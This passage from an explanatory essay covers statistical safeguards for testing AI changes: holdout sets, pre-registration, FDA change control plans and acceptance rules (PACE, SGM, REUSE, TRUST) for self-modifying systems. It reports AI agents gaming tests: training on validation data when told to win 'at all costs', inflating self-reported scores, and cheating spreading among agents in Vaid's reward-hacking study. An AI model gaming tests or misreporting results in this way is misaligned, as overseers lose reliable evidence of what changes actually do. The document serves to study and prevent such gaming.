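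These explanations are compatible, and some should also apply to AI agents. Agents built on the same model probably propose similar changes, and their recipes may be just as short. But an agent that reads the transcript of every failed task gets far more information than a person watching a leaderboard. Having many possible answers also no longer protects a test from overfitting if the agent can see the right one.

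### Measurements on agents

Bertran and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus develop models on eight datasets, for up to several hundred rounds each. The agents saw only their validation scores, which stayed close to scores on a hidden holdout set throughout. One-bit feedback from the Ladder worked at least as well as full scores on all eight datasets.

To test the short-recipe explanation, the researchers had a second agent rebuild the models without the validation data, from a description of at most 32 tokens (word fragments). It came within 5% of the original performance, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The researchers then gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". The validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score at 38 of 102 checkpoints, often because agents had trained on the validation examples.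 The second agent could not reproduce those gains.

The reassuring result therefore applies to agents that see only scores, on validation sets of at least 5,000 examples. Agents that improve a *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools and code around a model, often work with far fewer tasks and much richer feedback. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) divided the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for improving the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. Earlier experiments that optimised and tested on the same tasks had shown improvements. On the 34 new tasks, the four reported changes ranged from −1.4 to +1.2 points. A test with so few tasks could easily miss a true gain of a few points, but the contrast suggests that much of the earlier improvement was specific to the tasks used for optimisation.

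Feedback can also leak answers by accident. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents were improving a program that identifies passages in recordings of Quran recitation. The failure reports they received included the expected answers. For a second study, the researchers removed those answers from the reports and scored the final programs on recordings the agents had never used.

A large gap between validation and test scores can have causes other than adaptive reuse. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which choosing a research agent's final submission by its test score, instead of its validation score, raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points on a benchmark of Kaggle competitions. It attributes the increase to reuse of the validation set and to agents gaming their self-reported scores. But the winner's curse must account for some of the increase, because the experiments used the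 same test score to choose the submission and to decide the medal.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured how often a self-improving loop adopts changes that don't help. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that predicts types of forest cover. The researchers reused one evaluation set throughout and estimated each adopted change's true effect on 50,000 other examples. They compared several rules over 30 runs:

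| Rule for adopting a change | False acceptances (2,000 examples) | True gain (points) | False acceptances (10,000 examples) | True gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the round, if ahead | 75 | 7.0 | 71 | 7.2 |
| Paired test at the 5% level | 4 | 6.5 | 3 | 7.2 |
| Bonferroni over all 1,600 comparisons | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 6.9 |

A false acceptance here is an adopted change that didn't improve true performance. Under the most lenient rule, 19% of adopted changes were false acceptances, yet the final system was much better than the original, and the reused test set overstated its gain by only 0.4 points. Bonferroni prevented every false acceptance, but it also blocked most of the progress with 2,000 examples and very little of it with 10,000. Bonferroni worked in this experiment even though adaptive reuse violates its assumptions, which suggests that repeated testing and selection caused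 most of the harm. Sun and colleagues' own rule, REUSE, also corrects for how earlier decisions shape later candidates.

### Keeping some questions back

The most dependable protection is a set of questions that played no part in creating or choosing the candidates. Setting aside half of a 500-question test set loses less power than a developer might expect. With 9% disagreement, testing the best of twenty candidates on all 500 questions with a Bonferroni correction has a minimum detectable effect of 4.9 points. Choosing on 250 questions and testing the winner once on the other 250 lowers this to 4.7 points. For a hundred candidates, the figures are 5.5 and 4.7. The split makes the choice noisier, but the test is valid however adaptively the developer used the first half, and the winner's curse does not bias its estimate of the gain. Once the test result has influenced another candidate,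 the second half no longer offers this protection.

Many researchers do not report results on tasks that were kept out of selection. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, reviewed 90 studies of systems described as recursively self-improving and found that 60% reported such results.

New tasks from the same benchmark can share its flaws. *Bad Genius* (2026) distinguishes shortcuts that work only on particular tasks from shortcuts that exploit a regularity in the benchmark's set-up and so keep working on new tasks. To expose the second kind, the developer has to change the set-up as well as the tasks and measure how much of the gain remains.

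## Pre-registration and selective reporting

Even with fresh questions, a developer can decide what counts as success after seeing the results. If overall accuracy hasn't improved, they might find an improvement on the longer questions, or after excluding the runs that crashed, and report that instead.

*Pre-registration* guards against this by fixing the hypothesis, test and decision rule in a dated record beforehand. A 1997 US law first required it for many drug trials. Psychologists adopted it later, after attempts to replicate published experiments often failed. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) cites a large 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies reported a significant result, but only 36% of the replications did.

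### Held-out tests, registered reports and private plans

Pre-registration restricts which decisions a study's results can influence. It is a separate safeguard from a held-out test set, which restricts the data that can influence a candidate, and a study can have either one without the other. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from research on how far social media posts spread. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be right almost 100% of the time, largely because so few posts do. When the same kind of model predicts the number of re-posts from the same data, it explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both and published only the first would mislead readers without misusing the test set.

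In a *registered report*, a journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and agrees to publish whatever they find. This also prevents the journal from rejecting a paper because its result is disappointing. Registered reports require qualified reviewers at the planning stage, whereas pre-registration requires only a third party to record the date of the plan.

A private plan may keep a team honest, but outsiders can't check its date or learn about other plans that produced no useful results. Registries such as the Open Science Framework record the date of a plan and let the researcher keep it confidential for a while. A company testing its own prompts may only need to give the plan to a colleague with no stake in the change.

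Readers can compare a registration with the published result to see whether the researchers changed the outcome measure, the exclusions or the hypothesis. Researchers commonly present a hypothesis they formed after seeing the results as if it had come first, a practice called HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known").

Registration does not improve a bad measure. If OpenAI had registered its A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, with user ratings as the outcome, the update would still have passed. Registration also does not remove a confound, such as a hosting company switching models between two runs, or prevent someone from filing a false record.

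### One experiment in 2,430 versions

Vaccaro lists 31 choices and reporting practices that can change the result of an experiment on AI agents. Some are obvious, such as the model and the wording of the prompt. Papers rarely report others, such as the agent's token limit, how many times a failed request is retried, and whether a refusal is counted as a wrong answer, counted as a missing answer or followed by another attempt. The list is for experiments that treat agents like participants in a psychology study, but most of it applies equally to testing a change to an agent.

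To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro ran an experiment on *anchoring*, people's tendency to shift an estimate towards a number they have just seen. The design combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions. Each produced an anchoring index, where zero means the number had no effect. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

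The results ranged from clearly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the number, to above 1. A researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring by picking a version that looked reasonable. They could even have reported consistent anchoring in three models from three companies by choosing those three from the nine.

Part of this spread is probably real, since models may differ in how easily a number sways them and some questions may be more susceptible than others. Only the outlier rule is purely an analysis choice. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much researchers distort their results, and Vaccaro takes no position on whether language models show anchoring. The experiment does show that readers can infer little about the other 2,429 versions from a single reported one.

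Registering one version in advance would give a trustworthy answer to a very narrow question. For a general claim, Vaccaro suggests registering the whole range of models, prompts and settings and a rule for combining the results, and reporting all the results. A researcher who commits to three models and reports all three has much stronger evidence than one who tests six and reports the three that worked.

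### A sample registration

The shop from the first section, which wants its email agent to look up a customer's order before replying, might register this plan on 20 February:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The added instruction raises the share of emails the agent answers correctly |
| Versions | Baseline: prompt 41. Candidate: prompt 41 plus the one sentence attached. Same dated model version, tools and settings |
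| Tasks | The first 1,800 customer emails to arrive from 1 March, one per customer |
| Primary measure | Share of replies marked correct by a grader that does not know which version wrote them (grading model and instructions attached) |
| Margin and decision | Adopt the candidate if the whole 95% interval for the paired difference is above +1 point. Otherwise keep the baseline |
| Runs | Each version answers every email once, in one batch and in shuffled order |
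| Stopping rule | One test, after all 1,800 emails |
| Exclusions | Spam only, removed for both versions before either replies. Time-outs, refusals and empty replies count as wrong |
| Pilot attempts | 20 wordings tried on 200 emails from January. This one scored highest |

The margin is 1 point because the lookup makes every reply slower and more expensive, and the support staff decided that a smaller gain wouldn't justify that. If the two versions disagree on 9% of emails, the candidate needs a measured gain of about 2.4 points to pass. With a true gain of 3 points, it has about an 80% chance of passing.

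The rule on exclusions could easily decide the outcome. Suppose the order database times out on 36 emails during the candidate's run, and the baseline answers 22 of those correctly. Counting the time-outs as wrong makes the candidate's gain about 1.2 points smaller than excluding those emails. Either choice is defensible, but someone who had already seen both results would find it hard to choose fairly.

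The staff would need to correct statistically for the twenty pilot attempts only if they had tested on the January emails again. Vaccaro's template also has researchers describe their earlier attempts, including which models they tried and whether early results influenced the hypothesis.

### Six students and a two-part form

A researcher building a predictive model often can't say in advance which kind of model will work best. Hofman and colleagues therefore split pre-registration into two forms. The first, completed before any training, covers the research question, the outcome to predict, the data, the measure of success and the baselines for comparison. The second, completed after training but before the final test, covers the chosen model and its settings, any changes to the first form, and whether anyone has already looked at the test data.

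Six doctoral students in machine learning used the pre-registration forms in observed 90-minute sessions. They had to predict depression among teenagers from a survey that offered 12 possible outcomes and 24 predictors. Several needed reminders to commit to a definite plan. One wanted to register two ways of framing the problem and choose between them later. Another registered a plan to fill in missing values with the mean, later thought the most common value would be better, but kept the mean because of the form.

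The researchers then asked what each student would do if the test score came out lower than expected. Three described steps such as adjusting the model and retesting it on the same data, which would make the final score too optimistic unless they reported every attempt. Two of those three also thought they should be able to keep updating their registration, even though they had just spent over an hour with people explaining why they shouldn't.

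All but one of the students saw some benefit in registering. However, the study had no comparison group, and the people who designed the forms ran the sessions. It is therefore better evidence of how easily competent researchers make mistakes than of how much the forms help. Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, calls registration an honour system in a blog post, *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, and warns against treating it as proof that the science is good.

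### Missing failures and switched outcomes

Even if every published test is honest, the published record can be misleading because it leaves out failures. Suppose developers test 100 changes, of which 10 help. With 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, 8 of the helpful changes pass, along with 4 or 5 of the useless ones. If only the changes that pass are published, more than a third of the published improvements do nothing. This is *survivorship bias*. Readers can't correct for it without knowing how many attempts failed, and that number is unknown for projects such as the NanoGPT speedrun.

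A public registry reveals unpublished studies. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports*, a textbook chapter, describes how researchers documented publication bias in trials of treatments for depression. They could do so only because the trials were registered, since otherwise nobody would have known that the unpublished ones existed.

Registration doesn't guarantee that researchers will report what they registered. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, and the title of their 2019 paper refers to 58 "misreported trials". Many had switched outcomes, even though all five journals endorsed a standard that requires trials to report the outcomes they specified in advance. The registry made these switches detectable, but the journals had not been looking for them, and some were reluctant to print letters pointing them out.

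The evidence is mixed on whether pre-registered studies find smaller effects, as they should if selective reporting inflates results. Vaccaro writes that they tend to, and that they report more null results, citing three comparisons in psychology. But one of the three, by van den Akker and colleagues, did not find smaller effects. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret because researchers choose whether to register, and Hofman and colleagues point out that those who do may already be more careful.

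### Seventeen registered experiments on cheating

The pre-registration for the recent paper *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) was thorough but left some things open. The study tested whether cheating spreads among AI agents that can see one another's work. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail, and was told not to write code that games the tests. An honest agent could fail the test or report the fault. In one experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

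Before each of the 17 experiments, Vaid wrote a protocol that fixed the design, the number of agents, the primary outcome, the comparisons and the analysis code. Most experiments used 84 agents per condition, a number based on power simulations. The protocol also gave a predicted range for each result. This is stricter than predicting only that one group will cheat more, because a result can be in the predicted direction and still fall outside the range. Vaid dated any amendments made during an experiment and gave a reason for each.

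Two parts of the analysis came later, including a revision to the program that flagged possible cheats. Vaid revised it because only 78% of its flags were correct in the first experiment, and at least 99% were correct in the next six. The revision probably did little harm, because language models that didn't know which condition an agent was in checked every flag, and a submission counted as cheating only if they agreed. They also read a random tenth of the unflagged submissions to look for missed cheats.

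The other late addition was the pooled analysis, which Vaid planned after the experiments but before fitting the first pooled model. It compares the odds of cheating (the chance of cheating divided by the chance of not cheating) with and without an accepted cheat in view. With one in view, the odds are 119 times as high under one way of combining the experiments and 63 times as high under another. Both ratios are very large, so the late choice of method doesn't affect the conclusion. Vaid treats only the registered tests within each experiment as confirmatory.

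Pre-registration did not prevent a confound in Vaid's experiment. In the first round, before anyone had seen a teammate's work, 33% of agents in teams cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. To find out why, Vaid compared lone agents who were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted with team agents who were not told this. Of the lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents. Because the groups differed both in what they were told and in whether they worked in teams, the comparison can't isolate the effect of either. The statement about acceptance is still the more likely cause of the difference, since lone agents had rarely cheated without it.

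The total of 20,111 agents also overstates the independent evidence. An agent that works for three rounds counts three times, and almost half the total comes from 12 networks whose members influenced one another.

Vaid keeps the protocols in the project's own repository and will release them when the article is published, so for now readers have to trust that they match the paper. A copy in an independent registry would have been better evidence, because anyone who controls a repository can usually rewrite its history.

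### Medical devices that change after approval

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which developers may want to retrain regularly. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the maker describe future changes, and the tests they must pass, in the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application.

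The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaced a version from December 2024. It recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, include a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their benefits and risks. According to two lawyers, Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the protocol should specify test data kept separate from development, the performance measures, the acceptance criteria and the statistical plan, and should include a check that performance doesn't fall elsewhere.

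Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* describes one example, Apple's plan for the Apple Watch feature that detects irregular heart rhythms. The plan defined the "region of potential changes" to the algorithms and the tests each change would have to pass.

A plan of this kind has more force than an ordinary pre-registration, because a regulator reviews it and the maker must follow it. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), which covered the 2024 version, FDA staff explained that a change counts as authorised only if it appears in the plan, follows the stated methods and meets the stated criteria. If a change misses the criteria, the maker can't simply relax them and must assess the change under the ordinary rules, which usually means a new application.

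The rules also keep the baseline fixed, so that small losses can't add up from one device to the next. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that FDA originally authorised, without any changes made under the plan.

A pre-registered plan doesn't ensure that developers report their failures. A developer could retrain a model ten times and release the one version that passed, and the public might never learn about the other nine.

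So far, few makers use these plans, which are optional. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked at 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Of those 43, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for, including how the maker would notify users of a change. The study did not establish why so few makers used a plan.

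### Exploration, stale plans and faked registrations

Much useful work on AI begins with an unexpected observation, which nobody can register in advance. One of the students in the study by Hofman and colleagues worried that registration would have ruled out his earlier research on how transformer models behave, then realised that the research was exploratory and wouldn't have needed it. The usual reply is that researchers may explore freely, provided they label the results as exploratory and test the promising ones again. A developer can try fifty prompts without registering anything, and needs to register only the final comparison that will justify a decision or a public claim.

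A plan can also become outdated. The company hosting a model may withdraw it halfway through a test, or the first results may show that the tasks are too easy. Researchers can depart from a registered plan if they say so and explain why. Better still, they can register their response in advance. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researcher switches to harder questions from a reserve set if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. The shop could similarly state that if its model is withdrawn, it will rerun both versions on the replacement. Such rules take time to write and won't cover every problem, but readers are still better informed when researchers disclose a change.

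The most serious objection is that cheap experiments make registration easy to fake. John Horton and colleagues doubted its value "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". A researcher can run hundreds of versions, choose the best, register it as if it were new and run it once more. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because expense no longer discourages people from searching for a good result, and that the required pilot history makes lying riskier. Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem, because others can repeat the final version but can't see the versions the researcher abandoned.

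I think this reply justifies asking for registration but not relying on it. A dishonest researcher can leave out the pilot history, and an outsider will rarely be able to tell. It is safer to register the plan before the test data exist. The shop registered its plan on 20 February and tested it on emails that arrived from 1 March, so the staff could not have run the test beforehand. They could still have registered five plans and shown only the one that passed, so a registry should eventually make every plan public.

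## Acceptance rules for systems that modify themselves

A *self-modifying system* is an AI system that proposes changes to its own prompts, code, tools, training or weights and keeps some of them. It may decide whether to keep a change hundreds of times in a single run, so its developer has to set the rules for those decisions in advance. A team that changes its prompt a few times a year can instead register each test and leave the decision to a person.

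The *improver* is the part of the system that produces candidates. It is often a language model that reads the results of earlier attempts and suggests an edit. An *acceptance rule* then compares the candidate with the baseline and accepts or rejects it. An accepted candidate becomes the next baseline, which the improver edits in the following round. If the rule accepts a harmful edit, later candidates inherit the harm and only have to beat the weakened version.

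### Keeping every higher score

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes the usual rule as greedy, meaning that it keeps any candidate that scores higher than the baseline on a small, reused set of tasks. Whether this works depends on the quality of the proposals and the noise in the scores. Suppose proposals change true performance by −1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, so that about one in six is an improvement. With perfect measurement, the greedy rule would gain about 8 points in 100 rounds. With a standard error of 1.34 points and fresh tasks in every round, it would accept 27% of the proposals and lose about 7.5 points. If the average proposal were neutral, the same noisy rule would gain 24 points.

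This may be why greedy acceptance did well in the forest-cover experiment of Sun and colleagues, where it made many false acceptances but still produced a much better system. Greedy acceptance did worse in one of ZayxShawn's experiments, in which small Qwen2.5 models edited their own prompts for school arithmetic and no large improvement was available. The rule compared scores on the same 40 problems each time, and the models' answers varied randomly. It accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these brought no improvement on 120 separate problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 points on average. None of the largest model's accepted edits helped, and it finished where it had started.

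A lower error rate for each edit doesn't remove the problem of repeated testing. If each useless edit has a 1% chance of being accepted, the chance of accepting at least one out of 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

Scoring takes time and compute, so a self-modifying system should be able to stop testing a candidate once the answer is clear. Repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value raises the false-alarm rate. An *e-value* avoids this problem. It is a nonnegative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. One way to build an e-value is to bet against the null hypothesis.

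A bettor starts with 1 unit of play money and ignores tasks on which the two versions tie. On each remaining task, the bettor stakes half the current money on the candidate winning, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. After a win, a win, a loss and a win, the money goes from 1 to 1.5, 2.25, 1.125 and 1.69. If the candidate is no better than the baseline, a win is no more likely than a loss, so the average multiplier is at most 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 and the bettor can't expect to make money.

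Suppose the rule accepts the candidate when the money reaches 20. If a useless candidate reached 20 more than one time in twenty, a gambler who always stopped there would finish with more than 1 unit on average, which is impossible when the bets are fair. The chance that a useless candidate *ever* reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, however many tasks the developer runs and however often they look at the results. This is Ville's inequality. For an error rate of α, the threshold is 1/α.

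Being able to stop at any time makes the test harder to pass. With 30 wins and 15 losses, the money ends at 1.5³⁰ × 0.5¹⁵, or about 5.9, which is short of the 20 needed to pass. The sign test, which fixes the number of tasks in advance, gives the same record a p-value of 0.018. The best fixed stake for this record is a third of the money each time, and even that would give only 12.8. The order of wins and losses doesn't affect the final amount, but eight straight wins at the start would have taken the money past 20, and the candidate would have passed then.

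The size of the stake also limits which gains the test can detect. With a stake of one half, the money tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. A candidate whose true win rate is 57%, the rate in the example of 60 wins against 45, will probably never pass, even with unlimited tasks. A stake of one fifth lowers the limit to 55%, but then even a candidate that wins every disagreement needs 17 of them to pass.

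### PACE and the single candidate

PACE uses these bets with a stake of one half. It starts each candidate with 1 unit, accepts it if the total reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first. Each useless candidate then has at most a 5% chance of acceptance. This guarantee applies to each candidate separately rather than to a whole run, so 100 useless candidates could produce up to five false acceptances on average. The guarantee assumes that a useless candidate has no better than an even chance in each disagreement. This assumption can fail if the improver shaped the candidate using earlier results on the same tasks. ZayxShawn treats the effect of this reuse as a question for experiments.

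In the main experiment, ZayxShawn put a harmful instruction in the prompt, which the improver could remove. In all five runs on each model, PACE accepted only the edit that removed the instruction. Accuracy rose by 57 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 74 points for one with 3 billion. The greedy rule accepted about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them were false acceptances. Its accuracy gain matched PACE's on the smaller model but averaged only 54 points on the larger one, where it varied widely between runs. PACE scored about 18% fewer problems because it stopped early. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems was just as accurate.

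These effects are very large. To reach 20, a candidate needs at least eight more wins than losses, which is a 20-point lead on 40 problems. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, whose removal raised the score by about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average and the greedy rule gained 18. With only 40 problems, PACE would almost never detect a three-point gain.

### An error budget for the whole run

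*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance of making any false acceptance during a run. The name stands for Statistical Gödel Machine, after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Nobody can supply such proofs for most machine-learning systems, so SGM requires statistical evidence instead.

The developer chooses a total error budget δ and a maximum number of edits B, and SGM tests edit t at the level

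δₜ = δ / (t × H), with H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/B.

These levels add up to δ, which limits the chance of any false acceptance, as in a Bonferroni correction. In a second version, SGM first runs a quick screening test on each edit and uses the budget only for edits that pass.

An agent that runs indefinitely has no maximum number of edits. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, therefore gives the k-th tested edit a level of δ / (3.39 k ln²(k + 1)), which adds up to δ over an endless series. The constant is easy to get wrong: replacing 3.39 with 2 would spend 1.69 times the budget. With a total budget of 5%, the levels are:

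| Schedule | Edit 1 | Edit 10 | Edit 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for 100 edits | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| SGM, 100 edits | 0.96% | 0.096% | 0.0096% |
| Sengupta, no maximum | 3.1% | 0.026% | 0.0007% |

The last two schedules favour early edits, so a good idea that arrives late needs much stronger evidence.

Wu and colleagues tested SGM mainly on changes to training settings. On ImageNet-100, an image-recognition task, one change looked 2.9 points better in short training runs with four seeds. In longer runs with twelve seeds it was 4.0 points worse, and SGM rejected it. On CIFAR-100, another image task, SGM accepted one of ten proposals after 30 seeds, with accuracy rising from 56.1% to 61.6%. The published results list the same 56.1% for the old settings in both short and long runs, although longer training should have raised it. Some of the gain may therefore come from longer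 training.

SGM also has an e-value version, but its guarantee does not hold as written. The e-value carries over from one edit to the next, so a bad edit can pass because of an earlier good one. With an error budget of 10%, the threshold is 10. If a real improvement raises the e-value to 40, the next edit can reduce it by three quarters and still pass. Developers can fix this by restarting the e-value at 1 for each edit and requiring it to reach 1/δₜ, where δₜ is the share of the error budget assigned to edit t.

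Sengupta built a similar test into a coding agent, which records the result of each decision and the budget used in a "certificate". Sengupta says it is still an open question whether the guarantee holds when the agent generates its own proposals. The agent solved 4 or 5 more of 52 software issues with two strong models, but those runs left out the test for edits because it took too long, so the results don't measure how well that test works.

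### REUSE and the count of possible histories

An error budget for repeated tests does not by itself account for adaptive reuse of the evaluation set. REUSE, the rule that Sun and colleagues proposed in September 2026, limits the information the improver gets from that set and corrects for the information it still gets. The improver has unrestricted access to a separate development set. In each round, it learns which candidate, if any, the rule accepted, but it sees no scores or failed tasks from the evaluation set.

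With K candidates per round, this feedback leaves a limited number of possible histories. If the rule has accepted p candidates in the first t − 1 rounds, there are C(t − 1, p) ways to choose the rounds in which it did so and K ways to choose the winner in each. That makes C(t − 1, p) × K^p histories. As with one-bit feedback from the Ladder, each history can lead to only one set of candidates (given the development data and the improver's random choices), so a correction for multiple comparisons can cover them all. REUSE gives each comparison the budget

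δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)].

The first factor divides the total budget α among the rounds, and the second divides it among the possible numbers of acceptances. For each of these two factors, the reciprocals sum to 1 over an endless run. The remaining factors cover every history and every candidate in the current round.

REUSE then applies the one-sided sign test to each candidate at level δ/2. It uses the remaining δ/2 for a lower confidence bound on the size of the gain. If several candidates pass, REUSE accepts the one with the largest measured gain.

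The smallest true gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about

√(2d × ln(2/δ) / n),

where n is the number of tasks and d is the disagreement rate. With 2,000 tasks, 10% disagreement, 8 candidates a round and α = 5%, the calculation is:

| | Round 1, none accepted | Round 100, none accepted | Round 100, three accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| t(t + 1) | 2 | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| (p + 1)(p + 2) | 2 | 2 | 20 |
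| C(t − 1, p) | 1 | 1 | 156,849 |
| K^(p + 1) | 8 | 8 | 4,096 |
| δ | 0.0016 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| ln(2/δ) | 7.2 | 15.7 | 36.2 |
| Detectable gain (points) | 2.7 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

The formula is an approximation. If the two versions disagree on exactly 200 tasks, the sign test requires 123 wins against 77 losses in round 1, a measured gain of 2.3 points. In round 100, after three acceptances, it requires 157 wins against 43 losses, a measured gain of 5.7 points.

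About 2 points of the rise come from the three acceptances, because each one gives the improver information about the evaluation set. Sun and colleagues prove that a broad class of threshold rules needs some such rise. They do this by constructing an improver that attaches useless variations to small real gains and records which variations the rule accepts. It then combines the useless variations into a candidate that fits the evaluation set but has no true benefit, similar to the majority-vote attack on leaderboards. An ordinary improver is unlikely to do this, so REUSE is stricter than most runs need.

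Testing on new tasks brings the required gain back down. If the developer reserves half the error budget for a second set of 2,000 tasks, the smallest gain detectable in the first round on that set is 2.8 points.

The guarantee has two main assumptions. The evaluation tasks must be a random sample from the population of interest, drawn independently of the development data and the starting system. The improver must also learn nothing about these tasks except the acceptance decisions, so the guarantee breaks if the improver can read a log file from the evaluation or if a developer passes on a failed example.

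### What REUSE did in 200 rounds

In the forest-cover experiment, the rule with the most false acceptances built each round's candidates from one of the four highest-scoring versions so far. With 2,000 evaluation examples, it accepted 429 changes over 30 runs, and 89 of them (20.7%) brought no true improvement. REUSE accepted 97 changes with 2,000 examples and 177 with 10,000, and none were false acceptances. By the rule of three, zero out of 274 is compatible with a false-acceptance rate of up to about 1%. Systems using REUSE gained 7.0 points with the smaller set and 7.2 with the larger, about the same as with the best greedy rule.

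However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the acceptance rule, because only REUSE screened its drafts on 20,000 development examples before testing them on the evaluation set. In ten further runs, REUSE used the evaluation set about four times per run, with one candidate each time. The competing rules could test up to eight candidates in every round. Under the table's assumptions, the detectable gain in REUSE's fourth test, after three acceptances, is 3.1 points.

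A version of REUSE that tested one candidate every round also falsely accepted no changes, but with 2,000 examples it accepted an average of only one change per run, so much of REUSE's progress came from screening. Sun and colleagues also ran ten pairs of runs with 10,000 evaluation examples, only 500 development examples and a lenient screen. REUSE rejected all nine useless or harmful candidates that passed the screen. Without its final test, the system falsely accepted six changes, although its final performance was not significantly different.

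### TRUST and the share of bad updates

REUSE counts even one false acceptance in a long run as a failure. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) propose a looser standard, because rules that guard against any mistake may also block useful changes. Their rule, TRUST, limits the *false evolution rate*, which is the expected share of accepted updates that lower true performance by at least a tolerated loss, ε. This rate is the false discovery rate with a non-inferiority margin. In the main experiments, the limit was 30% and ε was 10 points.

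TRUST tests each candidate with an e-value. Under its default schedule for 30 rounds, the error level in a round is

(0.30 / 30) × (number of earlier acceptances + 1),

unless that exceeds a preset maximum. The money has to reach 100 for the first acceptance, but only 20 once the rule has accepted four updates. Acceptances make REUSE stricter because they reveal information. They make TRUST more lenient because one bad update is a smaller share of a longer list.

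A language model can also assign a candidate more or less of the remaining budget, after reading about the candidate and the earlier rounds. It must do this before the test, so the guarantee doesn't depend on its judgement. In one comparison, the final score was 44.9% with this step and 43.8% without it, a difference well within the noise.

The tolerated loss changes the bets. If the candidate's score minus the baseline's on a task is D, TRUST calculates Y = (1 + D)/2 and multiplies the money by

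1 + η(Y − u)/u,

where η is the stake and u is (1 − ε)/2, or 0.45 for a tolerated loss of 10 points. A tie gives Y = 0.5, which is above 0.45, so ties count in the candidate's favour. With a stake of one half, 86 ties in a row bring the money to 100. TRUST can therefore accept an edit that changes nothing, and this is intentional.

TRUST draws its tasks from one pool and returns them after each round. To correct for this reuse, it raises u by β times the probability that the next task has appeared in an earlier test. The experiments used β = 0.01. When every task has appeared before, u is 0.46 and the edit that changes nothing needs 109 ties.

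The guarantee depends on β being large enough. With these settings, a candidate that is truly at least 10 points worse must still appear at least 8 points worse, on average, on reused tasks. Gao and colleagues give no way to estimate β from data. In a trial on one benchmark, the share of accepted updates that were not improvements fell from 23% with β = 0 to 10% with β = 0.01 and to zero with β = 0.03.

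Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with other rules on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two models and five runs of 30 rounds for each combination. The agents edited their own prompts, memory and workflow. The rules used up to 200 validation tasks, and the researchers measured true performance on 300 others. On average, 45.59% of the updates that the greedy rule accepted were not improvements, compared with 2.78% for TRUST.

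That measurement is stricter than the guarantee because it counts every update that failed to help, not just those that lost 10 points or more. The theorem would have allowed far worse results. The 2.78% also comes from only two of TRUST's 30 runs. With 300 test tasks, chance could easily determine whether a small change counted as an improvement.

### Different meanings of a false acceptance

REUSE and TRUST do not count the same mistakes. An edit that costs 5 points is a false acceptance under REUSE but a tolerated one under TRUST. The low error rates in the two papers therefore can't be compared as if the rules had the same goal. The table gives the guarantees with the settings used in the main experiments:

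| Rule | What counts as a false acceptance | What the rule limits | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | The candidate is no better than the baseline | A 5% chance for each useless candidate | Earlier feedback on the tasks gives the candidate no advantage |
| SGM, with a divided budget | The candidate is no better than the baseline | A 10% chance of any in the run | Independent results, a stable evaluation, a maximum number of edits |
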